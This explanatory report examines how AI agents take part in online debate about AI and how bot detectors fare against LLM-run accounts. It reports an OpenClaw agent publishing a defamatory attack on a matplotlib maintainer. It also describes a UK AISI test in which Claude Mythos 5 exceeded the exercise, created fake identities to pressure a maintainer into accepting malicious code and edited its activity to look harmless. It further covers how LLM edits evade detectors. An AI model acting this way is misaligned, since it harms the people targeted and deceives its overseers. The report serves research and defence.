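# Detecting AI Agents in Public Debate About AI Behavior

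## What is an AI agent in a public debate, and what would it mean to detect one?

An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an interface for posting to a website, to carry out many steps without a person approving each one. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent told to follow a forum and join in when it has something to add can read the latest threads, write and publish a reply, and come back an hour later. An agent's operator is the person or organization that sets it up and can instruct or stop it.

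Researchers do not agree on where a chatbot ends and an agent begins. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, used four criteria instead of choosing a definition. A system had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal over several steps, change things in the world as well as converse, and handle loosely worded tasks. The survey also borrowed a scale of autonomy based on the human's role, from a user who directs each step to one who only watches. Some browser agents in the survey are close to the watching end, and users have little chance to step in once those agents have started.

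Readers of a forum, social network or comment page see only an account name and some posts. An LLM-driven account is any account whose posts a large language model writes, even if a person copies them from a chatbot into the comment box by hand. LLM-driven accounts therefore include every account that an agent posts from, as well as some that people run without an agent.

### How an agent takes part in a forum

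OpenClaw, an open-source program that Peter Steinberger built as a digital personal assistant, is a convenient example because anyone can inspect it. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reports that it had more than 114,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub when it was two months old. The operator runs it on a computer or a rented server. *ASTELD* (2026), a technical classification of agents, describes a single long-running process that connects a language model to messaging apps, tools and installable "skills", which are packages of instructions that teach the agent a new task. The model, its standing instructions, the schedule that activates it and the interface through which it posts are the parts that matter for a forum.

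The model has no memory between sessions, so each time it runs, the program has to supply everything the model needs as text. Much of that text comes from a folder of ordinary files. *Agent workspace*, a page in OpenClaw's official documentation, lists them: AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md holds the persona, tone and boundaries, USER.md holds the owner's preferences, and others hold a name and a memory. The program loads most of these files at the start of every session. The operator can rewrite any of them in a text editor, and the public cannot see them.

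The schedule separates this arrangement from a chatbot. In earlier versions of OpenClaw, it was called a "heartbeat". OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* explains that the program ran the model every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins), with instructions to read a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, and reply with a fixed phrase if nothing needed attention. OpenClaw has since retired that file. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first setup now creates one ordinary scheduled job, the "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider sets another interval. This job reports to the owner by private message, so a fresh installation does not argue on forums unless somebody gives it that task.

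Willison described how people set up agents to post on Moltbook, a forum for agents only that opened in January 2026. The operator sends the agent a link to a text file with commands for registering an account, reading posts, and adding posts and comments. The file also includes a few lines for the agent's periodic checklist, which tell it that if four or more hours have passed since its last visit, it should fetch a page of instructions from the forum's website and follow it. Agents can also post on other sites that accept posts from programs or let a browser agent fill in the comment box.

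*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces one such visit. When the timer fires, the program assembles the model's input. In the representative agent the paper examines, this input was about 25,300 tokens (word fragments) long before the model had read a single post. General instructions and tool descriptions took up about 17,600 tokens, and the persona, memory and other workspace files about 3,400. The input also contained the forum's latest instructions, including to upvote generously and to put engagement ahead of writing new posts. The agent then browses, writes a reply, sends it and discards the session. Unless it saves a note, it has no memory of the exchange on its next visit.

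A typical 200-token post therefore makes up less than 1% of what the model reads when it answers. The tally shows how much of an agent's contribution its readers cannot see, but a post's share of the text is a poor measure of its influence, since a model asked to reply to a post will attend to it however short it is.

### Four questions inside "is it a bot?"

**Did a machine write the text?** This question concerns a single message. Some programs try to answer it by looking for statistical traces of machine writing, but *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of covert campaigns on Telegram, cautions that they have limited reliability on short social-media posts in several languages. A "yes" would include many people who use a chatbot to fix their grammar.

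**Does a program run the account?** The evidence here is the account's profile, timing and connections. A bot detector is a program that weighs such evidence and classes the account as automated or human. Automation and machine writing can each occur without the other. A script that posts weather alerts from a template needs no language model, and a person can paste a chatbot's essay by hand. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, therefore measures how regular an account's posting times are separately from how formulaic its text is.

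An AI agent works from somebody's instructions even when nobody is watching it. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) uses the term "delegated agency" to describe how people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, tone and posting rules, and the agent acts within them. Owners may also shape their agents without meaning to. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and compared the two on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the owner had written no public description for the agent. Luo and colleagues attribute this resemblance to everyday use, but they could not see the private instruction files, so some of it may be deliberate.

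The answer to the third question is a matter of degree, but one distinction is fairly sharp. An agent is steered if its operator dictates or closely prompts particular posts, rather than setting general instructions and letting it find its own topics and words. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes a similar process that influence campaigns often use, in which the model produces material in bulk and human operators select, edit and publish it.

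**Is it working with other accounts?** Accounts that act together while hiding who runs them, or hiding that they are linked, engage in coordinated inauthentic behavior. All of the accounts may be run by people. Examining one account can't show whether it is part of such a group. *TeleTwin* notes that researchers turned from single accounts to the links between them, such as shared content or near-simultaneous posting, because sophisticated operations mix automated accounts with human-run ones.

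The same observation can be evidence on different questions. On an ordinary site, very regular posting suggests that a program runs the account. On a site where every participant is supposed to be an agent, regular posting is expected. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, instead used timing to address the third question, treating regular intervals as a sign of an agent left to its schedule and irregular ones as a sign of a person stepping in. Timing is weaker evidence than it looks in either setting, because an operator can write a post word for word and schedule it for the next slot.

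Five kinds of participant show how the answers combine.

| Participant | Did a machine write the text? | Does a program run the account? | Who decides what it says? | Is it working with other accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person polishing a comment with a chatbot | Partly | No | The person | Usually not |
| Disclosed agent | Yes | Yes, openly | The model, within its operator's standing instructions | Possibly; a label saying "AI" does not settle it |
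| Undisclosed agent | Yes | Yes, covertly | The model, within its operator's standing instructions | Possibly |
| Steered agent | Usually | Yes, at least in part | The operator, post by post | Possibly; one operator can run many |
| Person pretending to be an agent | Either | No, or only a simple script | The person | Possibly |

A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag a person who used a model to polish a comment and miss an impostor who typed every word. A perfect detector of automation would not flag the person who polished a comment, but it would also not distinguish an undisclosed agent, whose posts are largely the model's doing, from a steered agent, through which a person is speaking.

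Disclosed and undisclosed agents differ only in whether readers know they are AI, and agent products tend not to disclose this by default. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, 21 had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were AI. Six sent websites traffic that looked much like that of an ordinary Chrome browser on a home connection, and only seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that websites could use to verify them. These figures come from public documents up to the end of 2025, not from tests of the products, and 13 of the 30 are workplace tools that are unlikely to be used for posting on forums. The figures are therefore better evidence about industry practice than about forum accounts.

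Moltbook made it easy to be the impostor in the last row, a person posing as an agent. 10a Labs pointed out that a person could solve the forum's entry puzzle by hand and then post through its programming interface. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli, a security researcher who had gained write access to the site, said there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or a person.

### What a detector's score means

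Four numbers describe how well a detector works. Suppose a forum has 100 accounts, of which 10 are agents and 90 are humans. The base rate, the share of examined accounts that are agents, is 10%. If a detector flags 8 of the 10 agents, its recall, the share of agents it catches, is 80%. If it also flags 9 of the 90 humans, its false positive rate, the share of humans it wrongly flags, is 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are agents, is then 8 out of 17, or 47%.

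So a detector that catches most agents and clears nine humans in ten is wrong about more than half of the accounts it accuses. The reason is that there are so many more humans to be wrong about. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

In a forum of 1,000 accounts with only 10 agents, a base rate of 1%, the same detector still catches 8 of the agents but also flags 99 of the 990 humans, so its precision drops to about 7%. On a test set that is half agents and half humans, its precision would be 89%. The detector is the same in all three cases. Its recall and false positive rate can carry over from one forum to another if the accounts are of similar kinds, which is far from certain. Precision also depends on the base rate, which nobody knows for most of the web.

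To calculate any of the four numbers, someone must also decide what counts as an agent and know which accounts in the test are agents. Flags on steered agents are correct if the test counts those accounts as agents, and false positives if it counts them as people. A recall of 80% at detecting accounts run by programs doesn't show how often the detector can tell who chose the words.

### Why debate about AI behavior is a special case

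An undetected agent in a public debate can make an opinion look more popular than it is or add false claims. If the debate is about how AI systems behave, the agent may also be an example of what people are discussing, and readers may take its posts as evidence.

One of the Moltbook posts that Willison collected shows the difficulty. It described an agent that knew how the PlayStation 2's disc protection worked but could not explain it, because something went wrong with its output whenever it tried. According to the post, the fault seemed to affect only Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. The post also suggested a way for other agents to test themselves. Willison wrote that the bot appeared to be running into Anthropic's content filter.

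That may well be right. If an agent running on that model hit the filter and wrote about it unprompted, the post is roughly a first-hand report. If the operator noticed the fault and told the agent to describe it, the post is a person's claim, perhaps a true one. If a person posing as an agent made the whole thing up, the post is no evidence about Claude. If one operator had published ten similar posts from ten accounts, they would have looked like independent confirmation unless somebody found out that the accounts shared an operator. Knowing that a machine wrote the post would not show whether the agent wrote it unprompted or on the operator's instructions.

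Such posts are common on sites that agents use. Dube and colleagues analyzed 361,605 Moltbook posts and found that agents' own identity, capabilities or experiences were the subject of 10.4% of topics but 21.3% of posts. In some of these posts, agents write about losing their memory or question whether their interest in something is real. Dube and colleagues trace the pattern largely to the instruction files. The standard SOUL.md includes the line "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory", and a model trained on human writing about mortality and forgetting can easily continue from there. The researchers' explanation rests on inspecting the software and one representative agent's files, so the evidence is stronger for where the theme could come from than for how much of it comes from there.

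The files can also push the other way. *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment in artificial life, built its agents on OpenClaw and removed or inverted several of OpenClaw's defaults, including a clause against self-preservation and the framing of the agent as an assistant. If an agent with such edits wrote on a public forum that it wished to go on existing, the model would have produced the sentence without anyone dictating it, but the sentence would tell readers little about how that model behaves with its usual instructions.

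When Moltbook agents appeared to develop consciousness and declare hostility toward humanity, Li recounts, commentators cited the posts as evidence of emergent machine intelligence. Such posts can also enter the incident record, meaning the databases, monitors and counts that researchers and policymakers use to learn how AI systems have misbehaved. A mistake about who is posting can corrupt that record in two ways. An impostor's invention may be recorded as something an AI did, or a detector may flag a person's report of real AI misbehavior as a bot's because the person used a chatbot to tidy it up.

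## Have agents already joined arguments about AI behavior?

At least one agent almost certainly has. In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on a software volunteer who had turned down its code, and later argued in public about who should answer for what an agent does. There is strong evidence that a program wrote and posted the text, and weaker evidence that no person told it to. In a UK government test in July 2026, an agent made fake accounts to put pressure on a software maintainer. The testers have full transcripts of what it did, but the dispute was over a piece of code rather than AI behavior. The remaining examples are comments that somebody has signed as an agent, and there is little other evidence that agents wrote them.

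### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a popular Python library for drawing charts. Volunteer maintainers decide which changes go into it, and outsiders propose changes by opening "pull requests" on GitHub, where anyone can read the discussion. Willison (2026) noted that the account crabby-rathbun opened one in response to an issue labeled "Good first issue", about a minor speed improvement. The account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji, which Willison took as a hint that the account was connected to OpenClaw.

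Scott Shambaugh, one of Matplotlib's maintainers, closed the request. He gives his reasons in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The maintainers want a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on volunteers, and he had set this issue aside for beginners. He had spent longer describing and benchmarking the improvement than it would have taken him to make it, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

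The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* describes the post as an imitation of outrage. The agent had found similar fixes by Shambaugh, accused him of hypocrisy, and attributed the rejection to insecurity and prejudice. It later published an apology, promising to read project policies and focus its responses on the work rather than the people, but the original post stayed online.

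The post was an argument about AI, since the agent complained that a project had refused good code because an agent wrote it. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog instead of to his account or the GitHub thread. He was the post's target, and his figure is an impression rather than a formal count.

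The agent then turned to AI behavior, using itself as the example. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh quotes a GitHub comment in which the agent replied to the claim that its operator was responsible. The agent argued that a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss an employee, but an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. It added that its own operator had advised it to stop arguing with maintainers only after the attack.

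This is a bad argument, because an operator can switch the program off. It is also convenient for the operator. If the operator prompted the comment, it was a person defending their own conduct under the agent's name. Shambaugh found the comment confused, since the agent also wrote that it had deployed itself and given itself the advice, and he warned against giving it much weight.

### Who decided to write it?

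After Shambaugh asked his readers for forensic help, Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. A single person can't keep that up, so this is good evidence that a program ran the account. It shows little about who chose to attack Shambaugh, because the operator could have ordered the attack in one short message without disturbing the pattern. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day. The agent was mostly responding to other people, and he concluded that the plot reflected when American users were active.

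He lists other signs. The agent researched him and published back-to-back posts of around a thousand words, with obvious factual errors, too quickly for a person to have done it by hand. The blog's prose had common features of machine text, such as bold type, short lead-in questions and many em-dashes. The same signs would have appeared if an operator had typed "write something angry about this maintainer" into the agent's message window.

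The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. Shambaugh reproduces the fuller statement in a later post on The Shamblog. The agent was an OpenClaw instance on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, check GitHub on a schedule, and blog often about its work. The operator claimed that their other messages were mostly five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want".

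The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Between those denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The sentence is almost certainly missing a "not", but the error is in the statement that matters most.

The operator also shared the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. It begins by describing the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech, not back down when it is right, and not be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave usually need elaborate prompts to get around its safety training, but this file had none. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when some of the most combative lines had been added.

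With this in hand, Shambaugh gave odds on three explanations:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence he cites for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack with minimal operator involvement | 75% | The continuous activity, the speed, the persona file, the apology, the operator's denial |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout, waited six days to come forward, and may have invented the file |
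| There was no agent, and a person wrote the post or prompted it in a chat session | 5% | No attack like this had happened before, and an early study suggested that people were behind much of the activity on Moltbook |

The 5% for a human posing as an AI seems about right, perhaps even too high, since an impostor would have had to fake 59 hours of steady work on GitHub. The split between the other two explanations is much less certain. Shambaugh sees evidence of autonomy in the agent's own post about its configuration, which contains the same persona file except for a few missing lines at the end. But the operator could write to that blog, so the two copies are not independent. Without the operator's word and the file, there is only evidence that a program did the work and some reasoning about motive, such as Shambaugh's point that a troll would probably not have published an apology and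 then stopped.

He thinks it matters less than people suppose whether a person ordered the attack, because easy, untraceable harassment is bad news either way. Even if someone did order it, he argues, the agent still carried it out, whereas ChatGPT or Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites. One of his commenters replied that a clever operator would have asked for an emotional reply to discrimination rather than a hit piece, so the refusals of other chatbots prove little. The answer matters a good deal to anyone collecting evidence about AI behavior, because unprompted retaliation is evidence about how models pursue goals, while retaliation on request is evidence about how easily people can misuse them.

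No one can tie the attack to a particular model either. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. No developer's logs could therefore confirm the full story, and Shambaugh had records only of the agent's actions on GitHub.

### The sceptics

While the operator was still unknown, Gizmodo noticed a post on the agent's blog from before the attack, titled "Today's Topic". It was an unfilled template with blanks for what the writer had learned today and how the discovery changed its thinking. Gizmodo inferred that somebody had directed the agent to churn out breathless first-person posts whether or not anything had happened, and that a careless individual was responsible. It also observed that AI companies with a reputation for safety benefit from frightening stories about AI.

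The operator's statement confirms part of this, since the operator had told the agent to blog frequently and reflect on its work. Those instructions explain why the agent had a blog, and perhaps why its tone was so inflated. But a template for posts about bug fixes does not explain why the agent picked a named person to attack.

In *Malicious AI*, Schneier (2026) repeated on his well-known security blog Shambaugh's summary, which said the agent acted "autonomously". The first commenter, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody can know this without seeing the prompt, and that a human is to blame in any case. The point about blame would hold even if the agent had acted alone. The operator has since published a persona file and a description of the messages, but no message log, and nobody can confirm that the file is genuine, so the objection about evidence still stands.

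Others treated the question as settled. In introducing its research on agents that work against the people they serve, Anthropic (2026) cites the MJ Rathbun incident as a "real-world warning sign" and describes the agent as autonomous and trying to coerce the maintainer. That is the most likely reading, but by Shambaugh's own estimate it has a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

In its coverage of the incident, the technology news site Ars Technica attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. One warned that inaccurate content can become part of a persistent public record. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that someone had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it made them up when it could not open the page. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologized. The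 agent's attack and the fabricated quotations had both reached the public within days. Shambaugh was well placed to respond because he was alert, had his own blog, and knew how OpenClaw worked.

### Fake accounts in a UK government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in a simulated network, using seven models. It deliberately left internet access on and turned off the filters developers use to block cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in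 nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

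AISI has evidence here that is missing from the MJ Rathbun case. The institute knew which model was running and what instructions it had, and could read its reasoning step by step. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It invented supporters for its side of a public discussion because that looked like a way to finish its task. An agent could do the same in a discussion about AI, using a few fake users to vouch for a false report, but the July agent was trying to get code approved and had no position on AI to defend.

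AISI's security team discovered the agent after noticing unusual traffic leaving the institute's own systems; no bot detector had identified it. The institute then worked with GitHub to notify the users the model had interacted with.

Readers of the same report drew different lessons from it. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the testers had asked a system to hack and it did, and that talk of an AI "going rogue" hides the human choices involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organization Apollo Research, was more worried. He suspected that the behavior is hard to remove, because similar behavior had appeared at several developers with strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

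AISI's account partly supports both. The institute concedes that its set-up partly enabled the behavior and that a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules. But in other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and broke the limits anyway.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise, so AISI wanted to know whether it had honestly mistaken them for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident to find out. They took the summary of earlier work that the agent had been working from, stopped just before it submitted the malicious code, and inserted statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue in a simulation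 with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four such insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would hurt a real person. But with 16 insertions it still went on with the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it outright not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models compared showed a similar but smaller gap between answers and actions.

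Mythos 5 gave correct answers about the harm and attacked anyway. This may be the most useful result for public debate, because it means a forum agent's assurance that it would never deceive anyone deserves little weight. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that their findings come from cybersecurity exercises and may not apply in other settings.

They also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The newer Anthropic models did so in 0% to 1%, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, and a model that behaves well for that reason may not behave well outside a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on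 whether better training or awareness of the test explains the lower rates. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently credit the training.

### Comments signed by agents

The MJ Rathbun story attracted other comments presented as coming from agents. Under one of Shambaugh's posts is a long comment from "Ember", which introduces itself as an OpenClaw agent whose "human" posted the text on its behalf. Discussing how agents go wrong, Ember points out that it can edit its own persona file, and that an agent rewriting its personality without supervision could drift somewhere nobody intended. This fits what is known of OpenClaw, whose default persona file includes an invitation for the agent to change it. If Ember's account is true, an AI contributed openly to a debate about AI behavior, but a person chose to publish the comment, so it isn't evidence of an agent joining an argument by itself.

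In *Do We Already Think AIs Are Conscious?*, Berens quotes more reader comments on the affair. One, also signed Ember, calls MJ Rathbun's behavior indefensible. Another, signed MJ Rathbun, protests against a smear. By then anyone who had followed the news could have signed that name, and nothing in the text shows whether the agent, its operator or a joker did so. In *Misaligned PRs*, a blogger named Matt thought a comment under Shambaugh's story looked like the real work of an autonomous bot, but also noted the newer worry that humans are pretending to be bots.

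Under Shambaugh's post about the operator, a commenter promoted his own agent software, and other readers said he was an AI. The reply under his name said that he was human, complained of defamation, and acknowledged that AI had generated the comment. If that is true, the readers had recognized AI-generated text but mistaken the person who posted it for an AI.

None of these cases shows what share of the debate about AI comes from agents. Shambaugh's "quarter" is the proportion of commenters who sided with an agent, and most of those commenters may well have been people. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 come from a test with unusual settings. Measuring the share would require sampling accounts from the debate and establishing what each one is. Doing that for a single account, crabby-rathbun, took volunteers with a spreadsheet, a week of publicity and an anonymous confession, and it is still unclear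 who chose its words.

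## How do bot detectors work, and do they still find accounts run by language models?

Nobody can investigate thousands of accounts as closely as volunteers investigated crabby-rathbun, so a bot detector gives each account a score. Detectors can still find accounts run by language models if the accounts resemble those in their training data. The best detectors of 2025 and 2026 are right about such accounts more than 95% of the time. Their accuracy falls, sometimes to the level of guessing, when the accounts come from somewhere new or an operator is trying to evade detection. The datasets behind these results also contain no autonomous agents found on real websites.

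### Profiles, posts and followers

Most detectors are classifiers. Their developers collect accounts that somebody has labeled "bot" or "human" and describe each account as a list of numbers. A learning program looks for combinations of numbers that separate the two groups and applies them to accounts without labels. The program will use any difference between the groups in the training data, including quirks in how the developers collected the accounts.

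Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University built for Twitter, is a first-generation bot detector. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, explain that it calculates more than 1,000 features from an account's profile, posts and social network. It scores accounts from 0 to 5, with higher scores for more bot-like accounts. The features suited the bots of the time. According to Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, those bots posted often and regularly, connected with other accounts in odd patterns, and relied on hashtags and repetitive phrases. The labels came from people who judged accounts one by one.

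Text classifiers focus on what accounts post. One, published by Wei and Nguyen in 2019, processes an account's posts word by word and learns which word sequences bots tend to write. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on several older datasets in *BotSim*. It classified 96% of accounts correctly in a collection from 2015, but only 71% in TwiBot-20, a more varied set of Twitter accounts.

Graph neural networks also use the connections between accounts. Each account starts with a list of numbers describing its profile and posts. In each round, the network mixes the lists of an account's neighbors (the accounts it follows or that follow it) into the account's own list. After two rounds, the list also reflects the neighbors of its neighbors, and a classifier uses it to decide whether the account is a bot. An operator can easily give a bot a plausible profile but will find it harder to hide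 that most of its followers are also bots. BotRGCN, a 2021 detector, also treats different kinds of links separately.

These networks need to know who follows whom, and the two TwiBot datasets include that information. People labeled the accounts in TwiBot-20. TwiBot-22 is much larger and uses weak labels, which are guesses made by rules or other programs. *What Does the Bot Say?* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the training data as about 8,000 accounts for TwiBot-20 and 700,000 for TwiBot-22. Qiao and colleagues found that BotRGCN reached 87% accuracy on TwiBot-20 and 80% on TwiBot-22. They suspect that the weak labels explain the poorer results on the larger set, in which case some of the detector's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

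In a comparison by Feng and colleagues, Botometer correctly classified only 53% of the accounts in TwiBot-20, about what guessing would achieve. Those accounts predate ChatGPT, so detectors already did poorly on unfamiliar accounts before language models made detection harder.

### How language models changed the bots

Yang and Menczer found the first well-documented example of accounts run by a language model by searching Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase that ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. The search returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. The researchers checked a sample of 100 accounts by hand and judged that about three quarters were probably people quoting ChatGPT. But some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites. The researchers collected all 1,140 accounts that did so, found strong signs that they belonged to one network,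 and named it fox8 after one of the sites.

The fox8 accounts posted stolen selfies, promoted cryptocurrency, and followed, replied to and retweeted one another. About a quarter of their posts were original, and the rest were split about evenly between replies and retweets, a mix that looks normal on any single account. Their operator exposed them by publishing ChatGPT's output without filtering it. The researchers found 1,205 tweets that revealed the use of ChatGPT, and four fifths of them were refusals to write something harmful.

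With a cutoff at the middle of its scale, Botometer caught almost none of the fox8 accounts. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT came out, on bots that behaved differently. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, did no better. It gave probabilities near zero even to the tweets in which ChatGPT had said it was an AI.

A text classifier from OpenAI looked more promising. Its scores for single tweets were erratic, but its average score per account was higher for fox8 accounts (57.7) than for a comparison group of humans (48.6). Yang and Menczer chose the cutoff that best separated the two groups, which gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.84 out of 1.

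The researchers then tried the same cutoff on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and the classifier labeled 815 of them as bots. They did not believe that two in five accounts were bots, and when they examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others scored highly because they had only one or two very short tweets. The classifier gave both "thank you" and "amen" more than 60. OpenAI later withdrew it because it was unreliable.

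The older tools performed badly on the one network examined in the fox8 study. The study can't tell us how many other networks there were, because its search found only accounts whose operators had failed to filter out refusals. A simple keyword filter would have hidden all 1,140 accounts from the search.

Feng and colleagues tested what more careful operators could do. They had language models edit bot accounts from the two TwiBot datasets, rewriting posts to sound more human and suggesting whom to follow or unfollow. The largest drop in performance across several existing detectors and methods was 29.6%. The researchers edited copies of old records rather than running live accounts, so Twitter users had no chance to react to the edited bots.

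Language models also improved detection. When the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on 1,000 labeled accounts and combined its verdicts on profiles, posts and links, it reached 90% accuracy on TwiBot-20 and 77% on TwiBot-22, beating the strongest older detector on both. Detectors built on language models also held up better against the edited bots. Even so, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, a review of research up to 2024, that attackers have the advantage. An attacker can easily produce new variants until one gets through, while a defender has to check each case and loses users' trust with every false accusation.

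### High scores on familiar accounts

Researchers could not rely on other operators to be as careless as the one behind fox8, so several teams made their own bots. Qiao and colleagues built a simulated version of Reddit. They collected posts and comments from six news forums over the year ending in June 2024, along with 1,907 human accounts. They then added 1,000 accounts run by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, whose goal was to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics while passing as ordinary readers. The model selected what to post and whom to answer, and the researchers based the bots' activity levels on those of real users. The bots in the resulting dataset, BotSim-24, are closer to AI agents than the fox8 accounts, which seem to have followed preset rules and used ChatGPT only for the wording.

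Qiao and colleagues ran 11 detectors on BotSim-24. The word-by-word text classifier from 2019 got 51% right. Detectors that used only numbers from the profile, such as how often an account posted, got between 71% and 78%. BotRGCN, which had access to the replies between accounts, did best at 90%.

Its advantage came partly from a flaw in the simulation. The humans' comments came from an archive, so bots could reply to humans but humans never replied to bots. A graph neural network can learn to identify bots by this lack of human replies. To test this, the researchers reversed the direction of some links, creating replies from humans to bots. Performance fell as they reversed more links, but recovered when the proportion was high enough for the reversed links to form a pattern of their own. The researchers expect graph methods to weaken as people talk to bots more. That is already happening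 on a real site, where crabby-rathbun got many human replies.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, report higher scores. Their detector combines three kinds of data:

- **Profile.** This covers names, the biography, follower counts, the date the account opened and its settings. A small language model, GPT-2, reads the parts that are text.
- **Actions.** The program writes an account's history as a string of letters, one each for an original post, a retweet or a reply, and then compresses the string as if zipping a file. A repetitive history shrinks more.
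- **Posts.** Two detectors of machine-written text score every post, and the program summarizes the scores for each account.

TRACE-Bot classified 98.5% of accounts correctly on the fox8 data and 97.5% on BotSim-24. In both tests, Wang and colleagues randomly split a single dataset into training and test accounts, so the detector was tested on bots from the same network or simulation as those it was trained on. They did not train it on one dataset and test it on the other.

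They did remove parts of the detector to see what each contributed:

| Data used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

Profile data alone worked as well as the full detector on fox8 and better on BotSim-24, where action data alone did little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that profile data is a strong signal. There is another explanation for the fox8 result. The bots all belonged to one cryptocurrency network, while the humans came from Twitter datasets collected years before ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues' example of a correct detection is an account called "BTC Hope" with a biography full of cryptocurrency hashtags. These details help identify members of the fox8 network but are weak evidence that an account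 uses a language model.

TRACE-Bot may have detected the bots in BotSim-24 by the wording of their profiles. Besides numbers, it uses names and descriptions, which a language model wrote for the bots. Qiao and colleagues' profile-based detectors used only numbers and did much worse. The TRACE-Bot paper lists BotSim-24 as having 1,000 humans and 1,906 bots, almost exactly the reverse of the original dataset. If the experiments reversed the labels too, the reported accuracy would still be correct, but the recall would be for humans instead of bots.

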